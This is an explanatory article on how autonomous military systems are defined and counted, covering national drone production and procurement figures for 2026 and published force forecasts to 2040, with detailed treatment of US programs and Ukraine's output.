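# Projected fleets of autonomous military systems to 2040 and the strategic effects of coordinating them at scale

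## What counts as an autonomous military system

An autonomous military system is a vehicle or munition with no person aboard whose own software does part of its job, such as navigating or choosing a target, without continuous human control. Armed forces use these systems in the air, on land, at sea and underwater to carry supplies, clear mines, watch an enemy and attack. They are a subset of uncrewed systems, which also include machines that a person steers remotely the whole time. Public debate centers on two questions whose answers depend on which systems are counted: how many armed forces will have by 2040, and whether large numbers acting together could give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large and lasting that rivals could neither resist nor deter it.

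A drone can be uncrewed without being autonomous. *Robotics* (2026), from the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, treats robotics and artificial intelligence as fields that overlap only in part, and many military drones fall outside the overlap. A quadcopter that a pilot flies from the ground using a camera and a radio link, for example, relies entirely on the pilot's judgement. Such a drone is easy to stop by jamming its radio, and armies have two ways around that. They can put navigation or target recognition on board, so that the drone needs the pilot less, or they can trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot connected but adds no autonomy. A count of a country's "unjammable" drones therefore cannot be used as a count of its autonomous ones.

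### Autonomy by function

The main American text on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons. Its glossary calls a machine with a distant pilot a "remotely operated platform" and classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons, which act by themselves while a person watches and can stop the attack, also belong to this class. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still search for, track and identify targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself into a selected target without help.

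The definition depends on the word "select", which the directive interprets fairly strictly. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a munition against one known column has therefore selected the target, while an operator who sends it to hit any tank of a certain type in a valley has left the selection to the machine.

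Engineers have no equally sharp line. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adopt the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that no clear technical distinction separates "automated" from "autonomous", and they treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They propose that a definition specify how autonomous a weapon is and in which functions, instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous. They suggest using the steps of the military "kill chain" as the functions, which are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Four broader functions are enough to interpret most published figures: navigation, target recognition, engagement and coordination with other machines. The table applies the first three to some hypothetical machines, and splits engagement into choosing a target and carrying out the strike because the American categories depend on that distinction.

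| Invented machine | Finds its way | Recognises objects | Chooses the target | Completes the strike | US category, on a plain reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter under a pilot's control throughout | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Remotely operated platform |
| Drone flying to fixed coordinates | Software | Nobody | Operator, before launch | Software | Semi-autonomous |
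| Quadcopter that homes in on an object its pilot has marked | Operator, then software | Operator, then software | Operator | Software | Semi-autonomous |
| Munition that searches an area for any vehicle of a given type | Software | Software | Software | Software | Autonomous |

"Fully autonomous" usually means the last row. "Partly autonomous" can mean either of the two rows above it, which have little in common technically. The drone flying to coordinates needs no camera, while the homing quadcopter may be unable to navigate by itself until its pilot has brought it within sight of the target. The word "autonomous" is therefore of little use in a statistic unless the statistic specifies which function is autonomous.

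International definitions have moved close to the American one. An expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years on a text about lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN preparatory meeting. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in the Express Tribune, put the number of countries involved at 128. According to Lundgren and Wood, the agreed definition largely follows the American one and adds a condition about lethality: the system must be able to identify, select and attack a target with deadly effect without its operator's involvement. A weapon still counts if a human sets limits in advance, and the group's earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, already had a clause to that effect. An unofficial UN transcript of the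 closing session records a clarification that a system also counts if people set only a class of targets and the system works out which objects to attack.

Agreement on wording does not settle which systems to count. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American definition, read literally, covers missiles that home in on radar emissions, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. They also cite a much narrower definition in a 2017 British doctrine document, since replaced, which reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Under these definitions, one official could count every mine in a depot as autonomous and another could count none. Lundgren and Wood's own base definition stays near the American one, with two corrections. It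 covers only "machine-based" systems, which excludes attack dogs, and it adds the condition "if properly functioning", so that a weapon that breaks down still counts as autonomous. The second correction is sensible for law, but it can inflate an estimate of what an army could launch tomorrow by including broken drones.

Even with better wording, a weapon would still be hard to classify from its design alone, because its owner may let it do less than it can. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the human "in the loop" and the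 drone in the semi-autonomous class. The Turkish Kargu-2 is harder to classify. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human fully controls it during a strike, but a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described its possible use with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes.

A fleet can therefore change category through an order or a software update, without a single new airframe. American practice may be changing. In a report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reported that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The White House has also told the Pentagon to review the 2023 directive,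 so the definitions may change partway through any long series of fleet numbers.

### Stock, production and purchases

Even with a fixed definition, "how many drones a country has" can refer to three different quantities. The stock is the number of usable systems a military holds on a given date. Annual production is the number that factories make in a year. Planned purchases are the number a government intends to buy, often over several years and subject to budgets it has not yet passed.

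The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus deliveries, minus everything the military fired, crashed, wore out, scrapped or gave away. In a war, machines leave the stock as fast as they arrive, so a country can produce many and still hold few. Production also includes exports, which never enter the home country's stock, and purchases may include imports, which are not part of home production. Adding a purchase plan to a production figure usually counts the same machines twice, because next year's output will fill the order. Fielding is a further step, which the Department of Defense's directive defines as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Drones that sit in a warehouse with no trained crews, or are on trial with one unit, have been purchased but may be of no military use yet.

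A second counting mistake is to add unlike machines into one total. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it strikes, so a thousand of them can make at most a thousand attacks. A reusable aircraft with a 5 per cent risk of loss on each flight will make 20 flights on average before it is lost (1 divided by 0.05), so a thousand of them will make about 20,000 flights. An uncrewed ship's value depends on how long it can stay at sea and what it can carry, and a navy may own very few. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists military robots ranging from ground vehicles that haul ammunition and water to armed quadcopters and drone boats. A total of 10,000 "uncrewed systems" could therefore mean 10,000 quadcopters, or 9,990 quadcopters and ten ships. The informative figure for one-way drones is the number produced, as it is for artillery shells, while for ships and reusable aircraft it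 is the number in stock.

### An invented country

Suppose a country makes 1,000,000 small drones a year. On 31 December its forces hold 200,000 usable drones. Of those, 5,000 carry software that can finish an attack after the drone loses its radio link; a human pilot has to fly the rest to the point of impact.

One newspaper could report that the country has "a million autonomous weapons" and another could report "five thousand", both using the same official data. The first newspaper would have made two mistakes, which together inflate its figure by a factor of 200. It would have reported a year's production (1,000,000) as the stock (200,000), a factor of 5, and counted every drone as autonomous when only 5,000 can finish an attack without a link, a factor of 40. Correcting only one mistake would still leave a figure that is badly wrong. The second newspaper's figure is defensible if the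 article names the function. A projection needs both the stock, which is 200,000, and the autonomy share, which is the fraction of the stock that can complete a stated function without an operator's continuous control. For finishing an attack without a link, the autonomy share is 2.5 per cent.

Under the American directive, whether the country's 5,000 drones count as autonomous weapons depends on what happened before the link failed. If the pilot had already marked a target and the drone only flew on to it, the drone is semi-autonomous and the country's total is zero. If the software can search for and select a target itself, the total is 5,000. The description "can finish an attack after losing its link" fits both cases. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, was similarly borderline. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on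 their screens, but the drones could adjust their path and prioritise targets after losing the signal. The same article describes a harder case, in which a commander sends drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks down one by one, it is uncertain whether a human selected those targets.

A small autonomous stock today is weak evidence of a small one next year, because the stock can turn over quickly. In the example, if the stock stays level at 200,000 while a million new drones arrive each year, it turns over about five times a year, or once every 73 days. If the factories began fitting the software to every drone, the autonomous share could rise from 2.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within a few months, provided that units use up the old drones first.

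### Mass attack, formation and swarm

None of these figures indicates whether the machines work together, and the word "swarm" is most misleading on this point. Three different things look alike to an observer on the ground.

In a mass attack, many drones attack the same area within a short time. Each may have its own pilot or its own coordinates, and none needs information about the others. If the defenders shoot down a third of them, the rest continue with their original tasks, and the targets of the lost third go unhit unless somebody sends more. The attack works through numbers, because the defence runs out of time or interceptors. One operator may launch and direct a hundred such drones, which gives an operator ratio (systems per person directing them at the same time) of 100. This reduces the number of operators needed but does not make the drones a swarm, a distinction Bates and Quick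 (2025) insist on in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*.

A pre-programmed formation looks organised, but its coordination is planned in advance. In a drone light show, hundreds of aircraft draw a picture in the sky, and each can be following a path and timetable that somebody wrote beforehand. Bates and Quick imagine a military version in which a Blue force of 500 drones flies scripted formations under one operator, while each drone decides for itself how to avoid collisions and when to attack a nearby enemy. The Blue drones navigate and engage autonomously, so they may well count as autonomous weapons, but they do not divide the work among themselves. Several can attack one target while another escapes, and the group cannot make a new plan when the situation departs from the script.

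A swarm makes the new plan itself through autonomous coordination. Its members share what they sense, divide the tasks and reassign them when some members are lost, with no person directing each one. In Bates and Quick's example, the opposing Red force, also of 500 drones, jointly assesses the scene and assigns one drone to each target. It keeps a common picture over short-range links while jamming cuts it off from headquarters, and it has no leader whose loss would stop the rest. Bates and Quick wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of a true swarm anywhere. Their standard is strict, and Bates has a commercial interest in it, as head of a company that sells the kind of distributed software they say a swarm requires. Manufacturers have an incentive to use the word loosely, and they do. A practical test is to remove a fifth of the drones in mid-flight and see whether the others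 take over their tasks. Lundgren and Wood rightly list "swarmed" as an attribute separate from the level of autonomy, since unarmed scouting drones could pass that test and even the most autonomous single missile could not. The invented country's 5,000 drones might all fail it, in which case launching them together would be a mass attack but not a swarm.

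## Military drone production and official plans by country in 2026

Ukraine expects to make about 10 million drones in 2026. The United States, which has a far larger defence budget, assembles 300,000 to 400,000 a year and wants to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Comparable numbers are unknown for most other countries, including China, although its factories may be able to build more drones than any other country's.

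The figures vary in quality. Ukraine's come largely from President Volodymyr Zelensky, including a July claim reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The American production figure comes from *The Autonomous Battlefield* (QOSHE, 2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs article by David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan, who do not explain how they arrived at the figure. The American target is official and comes from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The best available source for Russia and China is *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026), a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus.

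| Country | Latest annual production | Stock | Official target | Source and reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | About 10 million expected in 2026; 3.5 million to nearly 5 million in 2025 | Unknown | 20 million a year (stated July 2026) | Struck-Feshchenko; Petraeus and Flanagan. Moderate: political claims and outside estimates agree only roughly |
| Russia | Unknown; launched more than 50,000 Shahed drones in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | RUSI. Low: launches are not production |
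| China | Unknown; one estimate of potential output is nearly 1 billion | Unknown | Unknown | RUSI. Very low: capacity estimate with no named source |
| United States | 300,000 to 400,000 | Unknown | More than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027 (stated June 2026); for the Army, a million within two to three years (stated November 2025) | Petraeus and Flanagan; Department of War. Targets are official; the production figure is an unexplained estimate |
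| Iran, Israel, Turkey, India, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, United Kingdom, France, Germany, Poland | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No comparable figure |

A country marked "unknown" in the table may still produce drones. Iran, for example, mass-produces strike drones, as Fox News noted in April 2026, and it designed the Shahed, a long-range one-way attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine. The numbers in the table therefore do not add up to a world total.

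The empty stock column is the bigger problem for a projection. Even for Ukraine, the country with the most production data, the stock has to be guessed. If Ukrainian forces held one month's output at the 2026 rate, they would have about 830,000 drones; one week's output would be about 190,000. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that operators launch 200,000 remotely controlled drones a month in Ukraine, or 2.4 million a year. That is about 1.1 million fewer than the lowest estimate of Ukraine's 2025 output. Some of the difference may be drones in storage, but training, defective drones and errors in both estimates could also account for it.

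### Ukraine

Estimates of Ukraine's output in 2025 differ by well over a million drones. Petraeus and Flanagan put it at about 3.5 million and Urbanski at about 4 million, while the highest estimates reach nearly 5 million. Urbanski's total includes "robotic systems", but there are probably too few ground robots and boats to explain a difference of half a million. A more likely explanation is that Ukraine has no single point at which drones are counted. About 1,300 companies share the government's funding, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Will Produce Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Seven Million Drones*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026. One estimate might count the drones the state orders, another those that workshops finish and a third those that brigades receive.

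The figures for 2026 differ even more, and some count different things. The Journal's figure, as reported by UA.News, is about 7 million drones of all types. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). His figure excludes bombers and interceptors. Zelensky's figure of 10 million is higher than both. He gave it in June as the expected total for the whole year, according to Костенко's *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (2026, in Ukrainian), but by July news reports were presenting it as Ukraine's current annual output.

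Travis Metz, acting director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has since given a figure close to Zelensky's. He told the Washington Examiner in late October that Ukraine had fielded 8 million quadcopters so far that year (Brest, 2026), which would be about 9.6 million over the full year at the same rate. But Metz may well have got the number from Ukrainian officials, and Firsov was recalling Zelensky's own earlier remarks, so these are not three independent estimates. Ukraine's defence ministry has also reported that its purchasing agency contracted 300 per cent more drones in 2026 than in 2025, which taken literally means four times as many (РБК-Україна, *У Трускавці відбувся фінал "Диких Дронів*, 2026). The figure covers only one buyer and may include drones not yet built, but it supports the claim that Ukraine's drone industry grew very fast.

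Published estimates of Ukraine's drone production imply very different growth rates. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to the Journal. Estimates range from 3.5 million to 5 million for 2025 and from 7 million to 10 million for 2026. Growth between those two years could therefore be as low as 40 per cent (from 5 million to 7 million), or output could nearly triple (from 3.5 million to 10 million). Projections that compound these rates for even a few years will differ enormously.

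Zelensky's target of 20 million drones a year would double the 2026 total. He says industry could already make several times more drones than the state can pay for, according to UA.News' *Ukraina jest w stanie produkować więcej dronów*. If he is right, the target depends mainly on funding, including from Ukraine's partners, and should not count as future production until someone has agreed to provide it.

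### Russia and China

Russia's figure of 50,000 Shaheds counts launches in 2025. Unless Russia began the year with a very large reserve, it must have obtained tens of thousands of these drones that year, so launches give a rough idea of supply. The figure excludes the small drones that both armies use at the front. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, writes that Ukraine and Russia build many millions of FPV drones a year, but he does not give Russia's share. Russia's 50,000 long-range Shaheds are not comparable to Ukraine's figure of 10 million, which consists mostly of quadcopters that reach perhaps 30 kilometres.

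China's figure is much less well supported. Urbanski cites "one widely cited estimate" that China's civilian drone factories could, if ordered to, make nearly a billion armed drones a year, about a hundred times what Ukraine expects to make in 2026. He does not say who made the estimate or what it assumes about explosives, trained crews or the time needed to convert a factory. He makes a good case that China has an enormous industrial advantage, noting that it installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 against 32,200 in the United States. But robot installations and estimates of emergency factory capacity reveal little about how many drones the People's Liberation Army owns or has ordered. Those two numbers are unknown, and they are the largest gap in any global baseline.

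### The Drone Dominance Program

The United States has the most detailed public plan for small attack drones. Under the Drone Dominance Program, which the Defense Innovation Unit runs, military operators fly competing drones through a series of missions called a Gauntlet, and the companies with the highest scores receive orders. The official schedule has four main rounds about six months apart, and the Pentagon later added an extra round for reusable bomber drones.

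| Round | Date | Planned purchase | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauntlet 1 | February 2026 | 30,000 | 22,320 on the order tracker; 13,440 delivered by 25 August 2026 |
| Gauntlet 2 | Late summer 2026 | About 60,000 | Winners announced in September 2026 |
| Gauntlet 2.5 (bombers) | 13 November 2026 | Unknown | Eight suppliers competed |
| Gauntlet 3 | About early 2027 | Unknown | Not yet held |
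| Gauntlet 4 | About autumn 2027 | Up to 150,000 | Not yet held |

Sources give three totals for the whole programme. The Department of War's programme page lists more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Metz told Brest in October that the Pentagon expects to buy roughly 300,000 for $1.1 billion. A total of 340,000 also circulates. The Pentagon has said that orders should grow from 30,000 in the first round to 150,000 in a later one. Adding the 60,000 from Gauntlet 2 makes 240,000. Another 60,000 in the remaining rounds would bring the total to 300,000, and another 100,000 would bring it to 340,000, so either of the larger totals could be right, depending on the size of future orders.

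According to Metz, the first two rounds cover 90,000 drones for about $450 million, or $5,000 each. That leaves $650 million of the budget, which would buy another 130,000 drones at the same price, for a total of about 220,000. The budget is therefore enough for the official figure of "more than 200,000" at today's prices. To reach 300,000, the programme would have to buy the 210,000 drones after the first two rounds for about $3,100 each, more than a third less.

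Officials describe 30,000 drones as already ordered, while the official tracker lists 22,320, but both figures refer to the same first round. In June, Breaking Defense (2026) found that the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones from ten of the eleven winning companies, 10,000 fewer than it had predicted. By late August the tracker showed 22,320 from all eleven. The Pentagon had promised extra orders to companies that delivered early, and it has since ordered 2,000 more drones from Neros and 1,320 more from the Ukrainian maker F-Drones. Even if the tracker leaves out both of these extra orders, the total is only 25,640. The rest of the 30,000 may be further extra orders, but they do not appear in the public figures.

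Deliveries began slowly and then sped up. By 18 June the Pentagon had accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). This fits Urbanski's statement that fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320, or at most 13 per cent, had arrived by mid-2026. That figure was accurate when it appeared but was soon out of date. Ten weeks later the share was 60 per cent, and in late October Metz said that the Pentagon had received most but not all of the order.

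The contracts required half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin found that after more than five months only three of the eleven companies had finished, and he blames a shortage of parts that meet American rules against Chinese components. Some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection, including all 2,000 from one of those three companies. The Pentagon had therefore formally accepted fewer than 13,440 drones by 25 August, and trained units probably had fewer still.

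These delays affect the Pentagon's 2027 target. The Pentagon says on its programme page that it intends to "purchase" more than 200,000 drones by 2027, but it used the word "field" in a June statement. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, puts the start of Gauntlet 3 about six months after Gauntlet 2, and Gauntlet 4 about six months after Gauntlet 3 finishes. The final competition would therefore take place in autumn 2027 at the earliest. If its winners needed four and a half months to deliver, the last drones would arrive in 2028. The Pentagon could well have 200,000 drones on order by the end of 2027, but it will struggle to get that many to units by then.

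Those drones will not be equally useful. According to officials quoted by Harper, only 24 per cent of the drones in Gauntlet 1 reached 10 kilometres, whereas all 11 models that the Pentagon tested at long distance in Gauntlet 2 reached 15 kilometres. Metz warned that drones stored in a warehouse quickly go out of date. He also said that the programme's main short-term purpose is to build up American industry, not to field drones, and that the armed forces need hundreds of thousands just for training. He said he had "no idea" whether the United States needs 100,000 drones in total, a million or ten million.

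### The Army's million and other American purchases

In November 2025 the US Army made public a larger aim, to buy a million drones within two to three years, or about 330,000 to 500,000 a year. By Petraeus and Flanagan's estimate, the lower rate roughly equals the number of drones that American factories now assemble each year, and the upper rate exceeds it. It is unclear how many of the Drone Dominance drones would count towards the million, so adding the two totals could count some drones twice.

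Smaller purchases are further along. The Marine Corps bought about 8,000 small attack drones from Neros for $17 million, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. This was a larger order than any single company received from the first Gauntlet, though it got far less attention.

In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous" and counter-drone systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). A breakdown by Executive Gov (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems. About 1,400 were uncrewed weapons and vessels, consisting of more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 surface and underwater vessels. The headline total is therefore about 18 times the number of uncrewed weapons and vessels,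 which may not all be able to function without an operator.

The Pentagon describes those 1,300 drones as weapons for precise strikes deep in enemy territory, so they are not equivalent to 1,300 quadcopters. Metz thinks long-range drones like these matter more to the United States than quadcopters do, because a war with China would be fought over much greater distances than the war in Ukraine. His office has asked companies for a drone that can fly at least 600 nautical miles (about 1,100 kilometres). The United States could therefore have far fewer drones than Ukraine in 2030 and still have what its commanders asked for.

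### The $55 billion request

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office set up in 2025, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. According to Fox News, the money would cover research, training, maintenance, ships, ground vehicles and the software to connect them, as well as drones, across all the armed services. The request has led to claims of an enormous American drone fleet. The full sum would buy almost 11 million drones at $5,000 each, but the Pentagon has no plan to spend it that way.

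About $53.6 billion of the money was also outside the regular budget, in a proposed reconciliation bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, roughly matching the amount requested through the regular budget, so it would be misleading to say that the House cut the request by 98 per cent. The committee did object to the rest of the plan, calling it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major purchases through a separate bill, according to MeriTalk's June report, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

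Senate appropriators went further in November, with a bill that has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group. They shared the House's reluctance to use reconciliation. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Mitch McConnell, the chairman of the defence subcommittee, said in June that a new reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds the practical objection that, almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, the government had committed only half of its money. Even if the $53.6 billion became law, much of it might not reach manufacturers in fiscal 2027.

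None of this was settled by the autumn. A separate annual law authorises defence programmes without funding them, and Congress had not passed the 2027 version when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed it in September. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if reconciliation failed. That would cover part of the shortfall, but it could hardly replace $50 billion in a year. The Pentagon says it invested more than $6 billion in uncrewed systems over the past year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. Roughly that level of spending is a safer baseline than the request.

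### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also creating a headquarters for these systems. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. It will be a functional combatant command, responsible for a type of activity worldwide rather than for a region. It should be operational by 1 October 2027, and an interim effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for it until then.

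The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a bill in June that provided for a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill would establish the command, but the committee says only that the bill permits the Pentagon to do so. Petraeus and Flanagan were right when they complained in March that no new force for uncrewed systems existed, but the plans have since changed.

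The reorganisation may make American figures easier to find. In July Hegseth put nearly all of the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone programmes under one office, which now oversees the Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The office's totals will still be incomplete because, according to Executive Gov, it does not handle the largest weapons programmes or the Navy's current medium-sized uncrewed ships, and those are the costliest uncrewed systems the United States is buying.

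### Ships, ground vehicles and larger aircraft

Uncrewed ships and vehicles are far less numerous than small drones, and the available counts are incomplete. The Pentagon sent about 100 uncrewed vessels to Central Command in 2026, a rare official figure that covers only one region in one year. No comparable figure is available for Ukraine, although Petraeus and Flanagan report that its uncrewed boats have sunk Russian warships and, in at least one case, shot down fighter jets.

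In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv used remotely controlled ground vehicles to lay and clear mines and to fire on Russian positions, in what was reportedly the first attack carried out entirely with uncrewed systems. In February 2026, a state-linked Chinese company displayed a robot dog with four anti-tank missiles at a Saudi arms fair and described it as ready for production. These examples do not show how many ground robots armies have bought.

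Larger reusable aircraft have a longer record. Petraeus and Flanagan put the American military's uncrewed aircraft at 90 in 2001 and nearly 11,000 in 2015. The table lists current fleets of uncrewed combat aircraft, such as jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters, as unknown, though their cost alone will keep them far less numerous than small drones. Reusable bombers fall between these aircraft and the small drones. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that the Pentagon tested some for the first time at Gauntlet 2.5 in Michigan, where six of the eight suppliers were Ukrainian. Orders from that round should be counted separately from one-way drones because these bombers are reusable.

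### The present autonomy share

Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that only thousands of drones have AI-assisted targeting good enough to find and attack a target without constant human steering, compared with millions that people fly remotely. Taken literally, that is a share between 0.01 per cent (1,000 in 10 million) and 0.5 per cent (10,000 in 2 million). They do not say whether they are counting a stock or a year's production, or how they arrived at the estimate. It is good enough to rule out the idea that the millions of drones in Ukraine are mostly autonomous weapons, but too imprecise for a projection.

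The share is higher for less demanding functions. Petraeus and Flanagan write that uncrewed systems on both sides in Ukraine increasingly switch to onboard programming and continue the mission when jamming cuts the link. The operator of the Shrike 10, a drone from the company that came top in the first Gauntlet, can mark a target up to a kilometre away. In one version, a tracking camera then guides the drone to the target even if the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, this version is semi-autonomous under the American directive. The number of drones with this kind of software is unknown, but it could be many times larger than the "thousands" that find their own targets.

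Official descriptions do not make clear how much the drones can do on their own. The Department of War calls the 200,000 drones it wants by 2027 "artificial intelligence-enabled", which could describe anything from a steadier video picture to a weapon that picks its own targets. The public results of the Gauntlets include range and scores, but not the share of drones that can complete a given function alone. Until buyers publish that share, the most defensible starting value for finding and striking targets is well under 1 per cent. The share that can keep flying after losing a link is unknown. Both shares could change quickly, because Ukrainian units update their drone software about every two weeks.

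## Published forecasts for the 2030s and 2040, and how earlier ones fared

No defence ministry, war college or think tank appears to have published a forecast of how many autonomous systems each country will have in 2035 or 2040. Nearly all the forecasts that look that far ahead are American, and most give no number that anyone could check later. Generals have guessed what share of the force will be robotic, the US Navy has set goals for uncrewed ships, and official studies describe the battlefield of 2040 without estimating how many machines will be on it.

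| Forecaster | Forecast | For | What it counts | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Robert Cone, US Army (2014) | 3,000 soldiers in a brigade instead of 4,000 | 2030–2040 | Soldiers | Suggestion in a speech |
| General Mark Milley, retired (2024) | 25 per cent to a third of the US military | 2034–2039 | Undefined | Personal guess |
| US Army Research Laboratory | Robots far outnumber humans | 2050 | Fighters on the ground | Workshop |
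| US Navy (2022) | About 150 large uncrewed vessels | 2045 | Stock | Long-term goal |
| US Navy (2026) | 83 uncrewed vessels | 2031 | Stock | Five-year purchase plan |
| US Navy (2026) | 72 medium uncrewed surface vessels | 2056 | Stock | 30-year plan, under review |
| US National Intelligence Council (2021) | No number | 2040 | Nothing | Consultation with experts |
| US Army War College (2023 and 2024) | No number | 2030–2040 | Nothing | Interviews and group scoring by student teams |

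The closest thing to a comparison between countries dates from around 2019 and stops at 2028. Statista's *The Countries Set To Dominate Drone Warfare* relays a Guardian analysis of forecasts by the defence publisher Jane's. Jane's expected the United States to buy 1,000 armed drones by 2028, China 68 and Russia 48. It probably meant aircraft like the American Reaper, which fires missiles and returns to base. The Russian figure may still prove right for large reusable aircraft, but it did not include the tens of thousands of one-way Shahed drones that Russia would launch.

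### Shares of a force

Milley, formerly the most senior officer in the US armed forces, guessed at a public event that "maybe 25% to a third of the U.S. military will be robotic" in ten to fifteen years, as Ceder reported in Army Times. He also expected other countries to design their forces similarly and the number of human troops to fall, according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts*.

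Milley did not say what the robots would make up a third of. If each person and each machine counts as one, a third means one machine for every two people. The Army's planned million drones would then be enough for a force of up to two million people, and his forecast could come true years early without robots replacing any soldiers. If he meant a third of combat units, or of the work that soldiers do, the forecast would require a much greater change, and nobody has published a way to measure it.

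A workshop at the US Army Research Laboratory went further and predicted that by 2050 robots would "greatly outnumber human fighters", according to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). This forecast has the same weakness, because an army that issued three quadcopters to every soldier would meet it today.

### The US Navy's uncrewed ships

Ships are easier to forecast than drones, because navies buy few of them and plan decades ahead. The latest American plan aims for 450 vessels by 2031, made up of 299 warships, 68 auxiliary ships and 83 uncrewed vessels, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). The Navy intends to buy 63 uncrewed vessels by then (47 medium surface vessels and 16 underwater vehicles), so the other 20 presumably include vessels it already owns or has ordered. Under the plan, 72 medium surface vessels would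 be in service by 2056, but according to its footnotes, the administration is still reviewing everything after the first five years.

The US Navy has changed its goal for uncrewed vessels in almost every recent plan. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of the Navy's Fiscal Year 2022 Shipbuilding Plan* reports that in 2021 the Navy had only a few prototypes and wanted 77 to 140 vessels by an unspecified date. A year later the goal was about 150 large uncrewed vessels, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy publishes new plan for more than 350 crewed ships*. The fiscal 2025 plan lowered it to 134 (Congressional Budget Office, 2025).

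The 2031 figure deserves more weight than these earlier goals because it is now backed by money and designs. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Defense One that several companies have mature designs or vessels under construction, so the Navy can go straight to series production. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that as recently as January 2025, neither the Navy nor the Congressional Budget Office could predict what the uncrewed fleet would cost, and The Hill quoted the budget office's warning that the vessels might not work as hoped. Clark has doubts about upkeep, because the plan adds about 100 ships, a third more than today, while the maintenance budget seems to rise only with inflation. He expects future Navy leaders to retire or idle some ships to save money, and they could well start with the uncrewed ones.

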